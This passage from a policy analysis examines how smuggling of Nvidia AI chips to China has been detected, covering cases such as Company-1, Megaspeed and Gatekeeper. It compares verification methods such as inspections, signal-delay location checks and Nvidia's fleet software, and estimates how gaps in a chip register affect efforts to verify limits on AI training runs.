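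The two departments replied that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, and that penalties in export cases had risen 18-fold compared with the previous one, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. They gave no dollar figures for the penalties. These results are real, but they do not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the list.

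Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive, so a wish to avoid warning the company cannot explain much of the delay in public action. A shortage of proof does not explain it well either, because the eventual listing did not depend on proof.

Diplomacy is a more likely reason for the delay in listing Megaspeed. Before that listing, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and the administration had held off on listing more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*, which recounts Reuters reporting. If diplomacy was the reason, the delay is weak evidence of how fast BIS can detect diversion, and outsiders cannot assume that officials are satisfied with a company because it is unlisted.

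Governments may also be slow to learn of diversions that other governments have discovered. RedState reports that Singapore asked for American help in tracing server shipments during its own inquiry, and that two people familiar with the case described Washington's cooperation as limited. A register shared between countries would be out of date until the country that discovered a diversion reported it.

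### What led to each discovery

Tips played a part in at least two American cases. Someone emailed BIS screenshots about the Thailand orders, and someone told agents about the New Jersey warehouse. In the Megaspeed case, however, Commerce credits its own monitoring of possible chip diversion. It has not described the suspicious activity it found.

Sellers noticed two of the schemes before any known official action. In the Thailand case, the server maker and chipmaker checked the buyer, and the sale failed. Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious of Company-1 but could not stop the orders for long. The reason BIS visited Company-1 in December 2025 is not public. Malaysian customs officers found the falsely declared servers at an airport, and reporters found the Shanghai rack through a loan document and a warranty database.

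Rajaraman and colleagues write that investigators reconstructed the ALX and Earthmade diversions from shipping and payment records, months or years afterward, and that the chips "reported nothing." Such records are good evidence once investigators suspect a company, but they do not necessarily give investigators a reason to suspect it. None of the public accounts of these cases begins with a routine count that found chips missing. The closest any case comes to detection through the chips themselves is the discovery of B300s in China Telecom's network.

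Tips are an unreliable way to find missing hardware because they depend on a witness being willing to talk. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told The Wire China that the Gatekeeper informant acted "out of the goodness of their heart." A bill in Congress would give people more incentive to report violations, and Grunewald would like BIS to be able to pay informants a share of the penalty.

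Rewards would probably shorten the lag most for large schemes, which need many helpers, any of whom could report the scheme. The group chat that directed the Gatekeeper relabeling had 20 to 30 members, and the alleged plan for Company-1's replicas called for about 100 people. Rewards would probably help less in catching a traveler with six chips in a suitcase, who has few accomplices.

### What BIS has to work with

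Finding schemes without a tip requires staff who can follow up weak signals. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in July 2026 that BIS was struggling to carry out its existing checks, mainly because its budget was relatively small and its technology outdated. They think the $450 million the administration requested for the agency for fiscal year 2027 would not be enough, even if Congress granted it.

That request is less than a fifth of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 alone allegedly spent on servers. It also has to fund BIS's licensing and enforcement for a wide range of other goods with both civilian and military uses.

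Even with more money, BIS cannot quickly replace experienced staff. The Wire China reports that the agency has lost employees steadily since the start of 2025. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration forced out two officials who worked on restricting China's technology. When an investigation lasts two or three years, the person who started it can easily leave before it ends.

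Physical inspections use up staff time fastest. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective but too labor-intensive and costly for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. The replicas at Company-1 show why a quick visit is not enough. Suppose an inspection team can open 50 servers a day and confirm that each one works. The 2,107 servers in Company-1's August audit would take

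2,107 ÷ 50 ≈ 42 working days,

or about two months for a single customer. Testing a random sample would be much faster, but the inspectors would still have to travel there and get permission to enter.

### Why recent schemes seem to have been caught quickly

In the table, the four schemes that began before 2024 took at least 26 months to become public, while several later ones took 14 months or less. This pattern would appear even if investigators had not become faster, because a scheme that began in 2025 can be in the table only if somebody found it within two years.

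Suppose ten schemes begin every January from 2023 to 2026. Investigators eventually find all of them, half after six months and half after 36 months, so the true average is 21 months. At the end of 2026, an analyst collects the known cases:

- All 20 of the six-month cases are public.
- Only the five 36-month cases from 2023 are public, since those from 2024 will not surface until January 2027.

The average of the known lags is

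(20 × 6 + 5 × 36) ÷ 25 = 12 months,

a little over half the true figure. The schemes from 2023 have an average lag of 21 months and the later ones an average of six, so detection seems to have become much faster, although nothing has changed.

It is fairer to compare schemes over the same length of time. None of the four schemes that began before 2024 became public within 14 months of starting, while at least three later ones did (Singapore, Gatekeeper and the Shanghai rack). This is weak evidence that detection improved, because Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. With more schemes in progress, investigators would catch more of them early even if their chance of catching any particular one stayed the same.

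Schemes that nobody ever finds cause a worse problem, because they have no lag to include in the average. If investigators catch only careless smugglers, and catch them within a year, the table will show a lag of less than a year however many careful smugglers escape. The observed lags therefore describe only the schemes that someone caught. The average lag for all diversion must be longer, and it is infinite if some schemes are never found.

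### Flow times lag

Even if investigators eventually found every scheme, the delay would leave a standing stock of undetected chips. In a steady trade,

undetected stock = monthly flow × average lag.

When lags differ, the stock of undetected chips depends on the average lag. If smugglers divert 1,000 chips a month, and investigators find half of them after four months and the other half after 24, the average lag is 14 months. The stock is 500 × 4 + 500 × 24 = 14,000 chips, the same as if every chip took 14 months to find.

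Smuggling was growing, so multiplying the latest flow by the lag would overstate the stock of undetected chips. If the lag is fixed, the undetected chips are those that smugglers moved during the most recent lag period. Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 H100e for 2024, or about 13,000 a month, and 480,000 for 2025, or 40,000 a month. Assuming that investigators would eventually find every smuggled chip and that the world total is 20 million H100e, the figures for the end of 2025 would be as follows.

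| Lag | Undetected at the end of 2025 | Share of the world's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 160,000 H100e | 0.8 percent |
| 14 months | About 507,000 H100e | 2.5 percent |
| 24 months | 639,000 H100e | 3.2 percent |

The four-month lag is the time to the first official action in Gatekeeper, and the 14-month lag is the time to the announcement. With a 14-month lag, the stock consists of everything from 2025 plus the last two months of 2024. Cutting the lag to four months would reduce the stock by more than two-thirds, even if investigators caught no more schemes.

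These flows depend partly on Epoch AI's assumed detection rate, but an estimate based on the Financial Times' reporting does not. The newspaper reported $1 billion of chip sales in three months, or about 44,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion, which is 14,700 a month. At that rate, a 14-month lag would leave about 205,000 H100e undetected, around 1 percent of the world total. This estimate has other weaknesses, because the newspaper covered only the sales it could document and the period was unusually busy for the gray market.

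A detection rate may be low partly because some of the chips counted as undetected have not been detected yet. When Epoch AI compiled its list of cases in April 2026, a typical lag of 14 months would have kept most shipments since February 2025 out of public view. Earthmade's alleged shipments, for example, became public six months later.

### Detecting, stopping and recovering

Detecting a past shipment does not recover the chips and may not prevent the next shipment. The ALX charges came after nearly three years of alleged exports, about a month after the last one. They probably helped end the scheme but came too late for almost everything it had shipped. In the Earthmade case, most of the alleged shipments were at least 21 months old when agents arrested Lui.

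Early detection is most valuable while officials can still intercept the chips. Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo, and the 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China are about a quarter of that. The rest include chips that agents detained and probably some that Lenovo never delivered. The Justice Department says the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the operation. In Florida, officials stopped the H200s and the supercomputers but not the 400 A100s that had left earlier.

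In these cases, officials are known to have recovered hardware only in the United States or in transit through a third country. They have not announced the return of any chips from China, where American agents cannot seize anything.

A register can be corrected without recovering the smuggled chips, but this requires knowing where they are now and who has them, which most discoveries don't reveal. Entries can therefore stay wrong after the smuggling is discovered, so multiplying the flow of smuggled chips by the detection lag underestimates the errors in a register. Of the hardware allegedly sent to China in the cases in the table, only the Shanghai rack has a published address.

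## Which checks would have caught the known cases

Routine checks of the chips' locations might have exposed some of the known schemes sooner than tips and old paperwork did. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten kinds of check that they think regulators or companies could have working within about a year. The documented schemes are a useful test of these checks because court papers describe the deceptions that each one would have had to detect.

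The two researchers rate site inspections, short-notice requests to return a chip, and location checks that time a chip's signal as highly effective. By this they mean that even a well-funded buyer with links to a government would find them hard to evade. They rate video inspection and thorough customer screening as medium, and document checks as low. They based these ratings on their own judgment, not on experiments.

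### Documents and customers

In a document check, an auditor picks some chips at random and follows each one through contracts, bills of lading, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts to the final data center's intake record. At Company-1, the Southeast Asian firm in the Super Micro case, this check would have found little wrong, because the servers did arrive there. The auditor would have needed a record of what left Company-1's warehouses afterward, which a smuggler is unlikely to hand over.

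The method suits the ALX case better. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, prosecutors allege that those GPUs went to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. A freight forwarder moves other people's goods and would not use H100s itself, so a record that ends with one is incomplete. But ALX could have named a false end user, and the auditor would then have had to contact that company independently.

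Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter customer screening for high-risk sales. The seller would collect the chips' intended use, the address where they will run, and the names of the buyer's owners and directors. It would then search company records for hidden links to restricted organizations. An auditor can also compare the order with the buyer's line of business, a check that Janford Realtor, supposedly a real estate firm in Florida, should have failed at once.

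Company-1 was a harder case because it could produce leases. The leases were allegedly false, but someone could have checked them with the landlord or the electricity supplier. That many servers would also have needed a large share of Thailand's data center capacity, so a screener could have asked, without a site visit, where the power was coming from.

Who does the screening also matters, because senior employees allegedly got around Super Micro's own compliance staff. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit outside auditors, a system that does not yet exist. They also propose that BIS compare the screening reports with shipment records to find large customers the seller failed to report. Even good screening cannot detect whether a customer later resold the chips, because it ends with the sale.

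### Looking at the hardware

For a site inspection, the company sends the inspectors a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. The inspectors then check a sample of the hardware against the list. Having the names in advance might have hindered Sun, who allegedly met the BIS officer under a false name. Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to check the stickers for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works.

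An inspection can reveal a problem even without a list, for example if the building is too small for the chips that should be in it. The August 2025 audit of Company-1 covered 2,107 servers in three warehouses. At roughly $250,000 each, they would be worth more than $500 million. A company that had bought them for its own use would have had a strong reason to plug them in, so the fact that they were still in boxes was a warning sign.

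Video inspection is cheaper. An auditor can direct an employee who carries a camera around the data center, or watch through fixed cameras. The main new risk is a fake video feed made with AI. To make faking harder, the auditor can ask for unscripted actions, such as holding up a code, and use cameras that digitally sign their footage and film one another.

A guided tour of Company-1 would have shown rows of labeled boxes, which evidently satisfied the people who saw them in person. Fixed cameras might have done better. In December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded men moving serial-number stickers, but apparently no one who would have objected was watching. If auditors had controlled a camera at the loading doors months earlier, they might have seen the real servers leave.

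Both methods work only in buildings that inspectors know about. Avellar and Grunewald point out that international nuclear inspectors, who concentrated on declared facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s. The warehouses near New York where workers relabeled the Gatekeeper chips would not have been on a list of data centers.

### Seven serial numbers

Inspectors rarely need to check every server. Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the seller's list are gone, and an inspector draws n serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. All n will be present with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so

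chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Bloomberg's figures left 37 percent of Megaspeed's imported chips unaccounted for. If 37 percent of the chips on a list were gone, seven serial numbers would be enough to find a gap with at least 95 percent probability:

1 − 0.63⁷ ≈ 96 percent.

If only 3 percent were gone, about the share of the world's computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have taken to China, the inspector would need 99:

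1 − 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 95 percent.

The size of the fleet hardly matters. Seven draws work about as well for 136,000 chips as for 1,000.

Diversion seems to be concentrated in a few buyers, which makes it easier to detect. If Company-1 diverted half of its servers, five random checks would have had a 97 percent chance of finding at least one missing. A small sample from each large buyer is therefore more useful than one big sample from the whole world. But smugglers could adapt by running a real cloud business and diverting only 3 percent of its chips. Seven random checks would then have only a 19 percent chance of finding a missing chip.

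A chip may also be missing because it broke. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, less than a tenth of the failure rate CNAS assumed. Even so, if an operator kept no record of its replacements for a year, a sample of 99 would include at least one scrapped chip about 36 percent of the time. At the CNAS rate, it would almost always include one. A gap of 37 percent is far too large for breakage to explain, but an inspector looking for a small gap needs good records of broken chips.

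The inspector also has to choose which chips to check from the seller's list, because a buyer could leave the missing chips off its own. That list must also be complete, and Nvidia's list for Megaspeed may not have been.

### When the servers are replicas

Using this arithmetic, the inspector would have reached the wrong conclusion at Company-1, where prosecutors say most of the servers were already in China. If he had drawn seven serial numbers, the staff would have led him to seven boxes with matching stickers, and he would have concluded with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 35 percent of the servers were gone.

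The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognize each chip, and a sticker is poor proof of identity. Attestation, a statement signed by the chip, is much better. The maker gives each chip a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and keeps the information needed to check its signatures. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector checks the signature. A replica cannot produce a valid signature because it lacks the key. A different genuine chip would sign with its own key, and a recorded reply would contain the wrong number.

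Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening servers by serial number, then confirming with attestation. Attestation requires a running server, which is awkward in a warehouse. At the 1,250 watts per chip that Grunewald's figures imply, an eight-chip server needs about 10 kilowatts, so inspectors might have to choose seven boxes and follow them to a building with enough power. That is a lot of trouble for one visit, but small compared with the value of the servers.

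Alternatively, BIS could issue random return requests, naming a chip by serial number and giving its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office by an established carrier. Officials would test the chip and send it back. The researchers think this would be only a small burden on honest owners, because data centers already swap out faulty chips and BIS could lend a replacement.

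Company-1 would have struggled with such a request, because it would have had to find one particular chip, probably in a customer's data center in China, and get it back across the border within two days. A warehouse of replicas would not have helped, as long as the embassy tested the chip as well as reading its label. But nobody has tried the method on AI chips, and it requires the central registry that BIS lacks. It would also need trained staff and secure storage at each post, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

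### Timing a chip's reply

Inspections and return requests check a few chips at a time. Signal delay could in principle check all of them, as often as the inspector likes. It depends on landmark servers, computers at known locations that the inspector trusts. To check a chip that should be in the Malaysian state of Johor:

1. A landmark server nearby sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
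2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, to be sure that the right chip replied.
4. The inspector converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, and the signal has to go both ways. If the reply takes t seconds,

maximum distance = 200,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometers,

or 100 kilometers for every millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away by fiber. Even at the full speed of light in a vacuum, the signal could not have come from more than 1,500 kilometers away. Mainland China is over 2,000 kilometers from Johor, so a chip that answers this quickly is not there. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers away, and a reply from the GB300 rack there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

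A slow reply proves much less, because it could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Johor with a bad connection. The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot establish that the chip is in China, so a failed test calls for investigation.

The time limit is hard to choose. Rajaraman and colleagues explain that each reply passes through the host computer's software, its network card and the internet, which all add varying delays. The limit must be loose enough to accept chips that are where their owners say they are, but each extra millisecond lets a smuggler keep a chip about 100 kilometers farther away by fiber. A private fiber line makes this easier because it can be much faster than the ordinary internet connection for which the inspector set the limit.

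How much this matters depends on the country. In Johor, a limit of 10 milliseconds leaves a wide margin. Bangkok is about 800 kilometers from the nearest part of China, so for Company-1, reportedly in Thailand, the limit would have needed to be under 8 milliseconds. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the border, which would require a limit below 2 milliseconds. Since C4ADS found chips going through Vietnam, the method may be weakest on a route that smugglers already use. More landmark servers would help, because chips still at their declared sites would then have one close by, but someone who took control of a landmark could fake its measurements.

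The cost is low compared with the price of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. That annual cost would buy one to four racks of GB300s at the price Megaspeed paid. Researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary version of the check on H100s.

In November 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues proposed replacing the internet connection with a 5G radio inside the chip's package. A licensed carrier would run a private cell at each approved data center, and the chip would stop computing if it repeatedly failed to prove its location. In their simulations, ordinary 5G was so variable that a smuggler could hide a fiber relay of well over 1,000 kilometers, while their low-delay version always detected a 300-kilometer relay. But the proposal has been tested only in simulation, with one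 device on an otherwise empty cell, and a real cell might serve thousands of chips. The simulations also did not include the check against a fake base station. The radio would have to be built into new chips, so it could not help track the millions already sold.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the network cannot reply, so the delay method does not cover shipping and storage. Company-1's servers allegedly went from a warehouse to China without ever running in Thailand, so the landmark servers would have received no reply rather than a suspicious one.

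A chip's failure to respond could still be a useful warning sign if the rules gave buyers a deadline. Without one, an honest owner waiting for electricity looks the same as a smuggler. Suppose every chip had to respond within 90 days of delivery and once a week after that. If Company-1's first large orders arrived in the summer of 2024, thousands of its chips would have missed the deadline by the end of that year. The company could have claimed the chips were in storage, but it would have had to invite an inspector to see them, and the inspector could have chosen seven to switch on.

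A deadline would create some false alarms, because some customers keep their data centers off the internet for security and some new hardware would still be in storage. The owners of these chips would need another way to prove where they are, such as inspections, and smugglers would presumably claim to be in the same situation.

### Nvidia's software

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia released it as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs.

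The data center's operator installs a small program on its servers, which sends Nvidia's cloud service information about temperature, power use and faults. The program cannot change anything on the server, and its code is public. Once a day, or on request, the service also checks signed evidence from each chip to confirm that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. This evidence does not show where the chip is. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the location estimate uses data from the GPU and measurements of network delay.

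The signed check is available only for Blackwell chips and their successors, the Vera Rubin series, according to Nvidia's introduction to the service. It does not work for the H100s and H200s involved in most of the smaller smuggling cases, although the demonstration of delay-based location used H100s. The service does not support A100s at all.

A smuggler could also remove the program, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, or never install it. So the software mainly shows which customers can account for their chips, and only if those customers take part. By early November 2026, Nvidia had reportedly begun to require Southeast Asian cloud companies to enroll if they wanted official partner status. Enrollment was voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

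On November 30 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the service, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If all of them were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, or a little over 1 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties customers face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

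The new requirement seems well suited to a company like Megaspeed, a cloud provider with thousands of Blackwell chips in working data centers. It would do less about buyers like Company-1 that claim to want servers for themselves, unless Nvidia extends it to them.

### Trackers and national rules

American officials have reportedly hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to be diverted. A tracker has its own battery, so it can report while the chips are in transit or storage, when the delay method can't locate them. It could have followed Company-1's servers from the warehouse to China, at least until someone repacked them and threw the tracker away with the box. But officials can use trackers only on shipments they already suspect, because they couldn't put one in every box and keep it secret.

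Malaysia's permit rule gives customs officers a reason to seize servers labeled as something else, but officers still have to open the right boxes to find them. Gigabyte shipped the GB300 rack to Malaysia after the rule took effect, and the rack still reached Shanghai.

The power figures that Malaysia plans to collect from data centers could catch more. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for use as a rough measure of computing activity. It cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, but that isn't necessary for spotting that chips may be missing. A data center that is supposed to have 10,000 chips should be using about 12 megawatts, so a reading of 3 megawatts would be a good reason to visit.

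Singapore's government has claimed to know how the chips used there are deployed. Even if it does, that knowledge covers few of the chips in the known cases, because servers sold through Singapore often went elsewhere. To catch those cases, the government would also need to know which chips had passed through Singapore's companies and where they went next.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

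The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act unanimously in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the administration had not endorsed the act at that point. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to keep the act in the final package. The act was not yet law because the defense bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

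The Chip Security Act's effect on smuggling would depend on which methods the Commerce Department accepts. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version, allowed signal checks, periodic site audits, or certificates from American-owned companies that control their chips securely. These methods differ greatly in strength. Company-1 allegedly defeated a site audit with stickers and empty machines, but empty machines could not have passed a signal check that required them to sign a random number.

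Nvidia's public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it wrote that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* similarly argues that the location feature could compromise the systems that use the chips. Other critics worry about customers' privacy and expect a location-reporting requirement to lead to more intrusive controls.

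Supporters reply that the bill explicitly rules out requiring a kill switch or anything that disables a chip outside a permitted area, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. This is a good answer to Nvidia's claim about kill switches, but a weaker one to the general security worry, because any program that responds to outsiders can have bugs. However, Nvidia already offers such a program and wants customers to install it, so the risk is hard to present as unacceptable.

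The worry about further controls is better founded, because Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before going online.

The semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account to MIT Technology Review, whose reporting appears in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software are better evidence that the basic method works, but neither shows how well it would work against owners trying to defeat it.

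The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that an imperfect check would still deter large projects, because the owner would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive for a data center full of smuggled servers but much less so for a dealer with a few dozen chips.

### Methods against cases

Nobody has tested these methods on the known schemes, so the verdicts below are the author's inferences from the public record. They assume that inspectors had a complete list of serial numbers from the seller, made chips prove their identity where the method allows it, and treated a chip's prolonged failure to respond as a failed location check. They also assume that location checks covered only exported chips, as the Chip Security Act would. Because of this last assumption, the methods that look for hardware do badly in the Florida and Gatekeeper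 cases, which began with domestic sales. Extending the register to American buyers would change several of those verdicts.

The table omits the Thailand orders, which ordinary screening stopped before delivery. "Would catch" means that the check would probably have exposed the scheme within months, not that anyone would have recovered the chips.

| Case | Documents | Customer screening | Site inspection | Video | Random returns | Signal delay |
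|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1 (Super Micro) | Would miss | Might catch | Would catch | Might catch | Would catch | Would catch |
| Megaspeed, if the chips were diverted | Might catch | Might catch | Would catch | Might catch | Would catch | Would catch |
| Earthmade | Might catch | Might catch | Would catch | Might catch | Would catch | Might catch; some chips were older models |
| Shanghai rack | Would miss | Might catch | Would catch | Might catch | Would catch | Would catch |
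| Janford Realtor (Florida) | Might catch | Would catch | Would miss | Would miss | Would miss | Would miss |
| Gatekeeper | Might catch | Might catch | Would miss | Would miss | Would miss | Would miss |
| Student with six chips | Would miss | Would miss | Would miss | Would miss | Would miss | Might catch |

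## How large a gap matters for claims about AI training

An export official can tolerate some smuggling if most chips stay out of China. The claim that no hidden chips took part in an AI training run is much harder to establish, because one undiscovered cluster could make it false.

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 50,000 listed chips, and each chip signs a record of the programs it ran. If the signing keys are secure, an inspector can be confident about what those chips ran. But the inspector gets no records from unlisted chips, and can't tell from the listed chips' records whether any unlisted chips exist.

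The inspector can learn more by re-running parts of the recorded work on a computer that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses this approach. If the results match the records, the declared chips probably did all the computing that turned the starting model into the finished one, without help from hidden chips. A match does not rule out that another model, running on hidden chips, wrote some of the training data. It also gives no evidence about a second model that the company never declared.

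*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats declared and undeclared uses as separate problems. After verifiers have accounted for all the work done in known data centers, they still have to show that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. That evidence has to come from sources other than the declared chips, such as sales records, whistleblowers, staff interviews or intelligence agencies.

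### A training run in chip-days

Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is 50 times the size at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, a threshold that Ansari describes. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If about 40 percent of that speed is useful, each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so

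A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations per day. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 14.5 million chip-days.

That is 145 days on 100,000 H100s, or a year on about 40,000.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock is 660,000 H100e, which it notes is roughly the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. If all the smuggled chips worked together, they could finish the run in 22 days. The run would take 50 days with the stock at the low end of Epoch AI's range and nine days at the high end. No evidence suggests that one buyer controls the whole stock, but a buyer with 6 percent of the median estimate could finish the run in a year.

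The 40,000 chips needed for a one-year run are 0.2 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100e, so a register that is 99.8 percent complete could miss enough chips for that run. If the world's stock doubled and the register stayed 99.8 percent complete, the missing chips would double to 80,000 and could finish the same run in six months. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that even if most chips remain easy to track, the untracked ones could be numerous enough for a large training run.

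If a run needs R chip-days, the world has N H100e and the run may take T days, a register leaves too little computing power unaccounted for only if

completeness > 1 − R ÷ (N × T).

The table applies this to one-year training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and verification. Four of them would prohibit training above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

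| Size of run, in operations | Chip-days | H100s needed for a year | Completeness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 79 | 99.9996 percent |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 790 | 99.996 percent |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 14.5 million | 40,000 | 99.8 percent |
| 10²⁷ | 29 million | 79,000 | 99.6 percent |

At the lowest limit, 10²⁴ operations, even a small smuggling case matters. The 400 A100s in the Florida case, equivalent to 126 H100s in computing power, could exceed that limit in about 230 days. Ruling out a gap this small would require a register that is 99.9996 percent complete. No register of physical goods is likely to be that complete, so an agreement with such a low limit would have to rely heavily on other evidence.

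These figures depend on several assumptions. At 20 percent useful speed instead of 40, the run would need twice as many chip-days. The calculation also assumes that the chips run without interruption, and it omits the experiments and failed attempts that usually precede a large run. On the other hand, it assumes that all the training happens on hidden chips. A company that did half the training on declared chips, and disguised that work, would need only half as many hidden ones.

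Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 40,000 H100s a year to train today would take about 13,000 next year. A gap that was harmless when a register opened could therefore become dangerous even if no more chips were smuggled.

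### Training before anyone notices

The calculation assumes the run takes a year, but a secret run may have to finish before anyone discovers the chips. In the Gatekeeper case, officials first acted after four months, and the public learned of the case after 14. A buyer would need about 119,000 H100s to finish in four months, 34,000 to finish in 14 months, and 20,000 to finish in two years. These figures don't include installation time. If installation took six of the 14 months, the buyer would need about 60,000.

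Company-1 allegedly shipped $510 million worth of servers in the spring of 2025, which held about 28,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. If one buyer had connected them all by mid-May, the buyer could have completed about 60 percent of the run before prosecutors announced charges ten months later. The servers could have kept running after the charges, so the buyer could have finished by the autumn of 2026.

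Detecting hidden chips is useful to a verifier even when it comes too late to prevent the training. Someone who declared in December 2025 that there were too few hidden chips for a large training run would have had reason to reconsider in March 2026. Such a declaration should therefore stay open to revision for at least as long as hidden chips usually take to detect.

### Whether smuggled chips are together

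This assumes that one organization controls the hidden chips and can connect them. Gray-market cases suggest that many smuggled chips are widely scattered. A buyer with only the chips from one of the 300-chip orders that a dealer described would need more than 130 years to complete the example run. With the 4,800 chips in the largest single-broker order on Epoch AI's list, the run would still take eight years.

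A large cluster also needs a suitable building, fast connections between chips and a lot of electricity. At the 1,000 to 1,250 watts per chip implied by published estimates, 100,000 H100s would draw 100 to 125 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can detect most data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. They cite a test in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below it. The test was small, and nobody was trying to hide the buildings. Even so, the difficulty of hiding a large data center is a good reason not to treat 660,000 smuggled H100e as a single secret supercomputer.

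The evidence about the largest cases is less reassuring. Super Micro and Megaspeed dominate Epoch AI's list, so most of the chips were concentrated when they left, or may have left, the legitimate supply chain. It is much less clear what happened to them afterward. Company-1's servers allegedly passed through several brokers, so they may have gone to many buyers. But if half of the servers went to a single company, that company could finish the example run in about 205 days.

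The Shanghai data center is the best-documented destination, but there is no public evidence of a cluster of that size there. Even if every network card in its inventory were paired with an H100, the data center would have roughly 10,000 chips, which would take four years to complete the run.

Smuggled chips can also be hidden inside a declared data center. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes ways to do this, such as putting the chips in a secret room, in an area that supposedly has no chips, or among the declared servers. The data center would already have power and cooling, and a legitimate reason to use them. If it held 100,000 declared chips, the power used by another 10,000 might look like ordinary variation on a meter, and satellite images would show nothing unusual.

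Distributed training, in which several sites work on the same model, also weakens the argument that scattered chips matter less for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Twenty such groups would total 100,000 chips, and each site would draw only 5 or 6 megawatts. The run would probably be less efficient, because data moves much more slowly between cities than within a building, and the traffic could attract attention. Still, partly because of this possibility, Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of looking mainly for secret data centers.

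The scattering of smuggled chips among small buyers offers little protection once a model is trained. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on only a few. Small buyers who could never train a leading model could therefore still run a stolen or openly published one.

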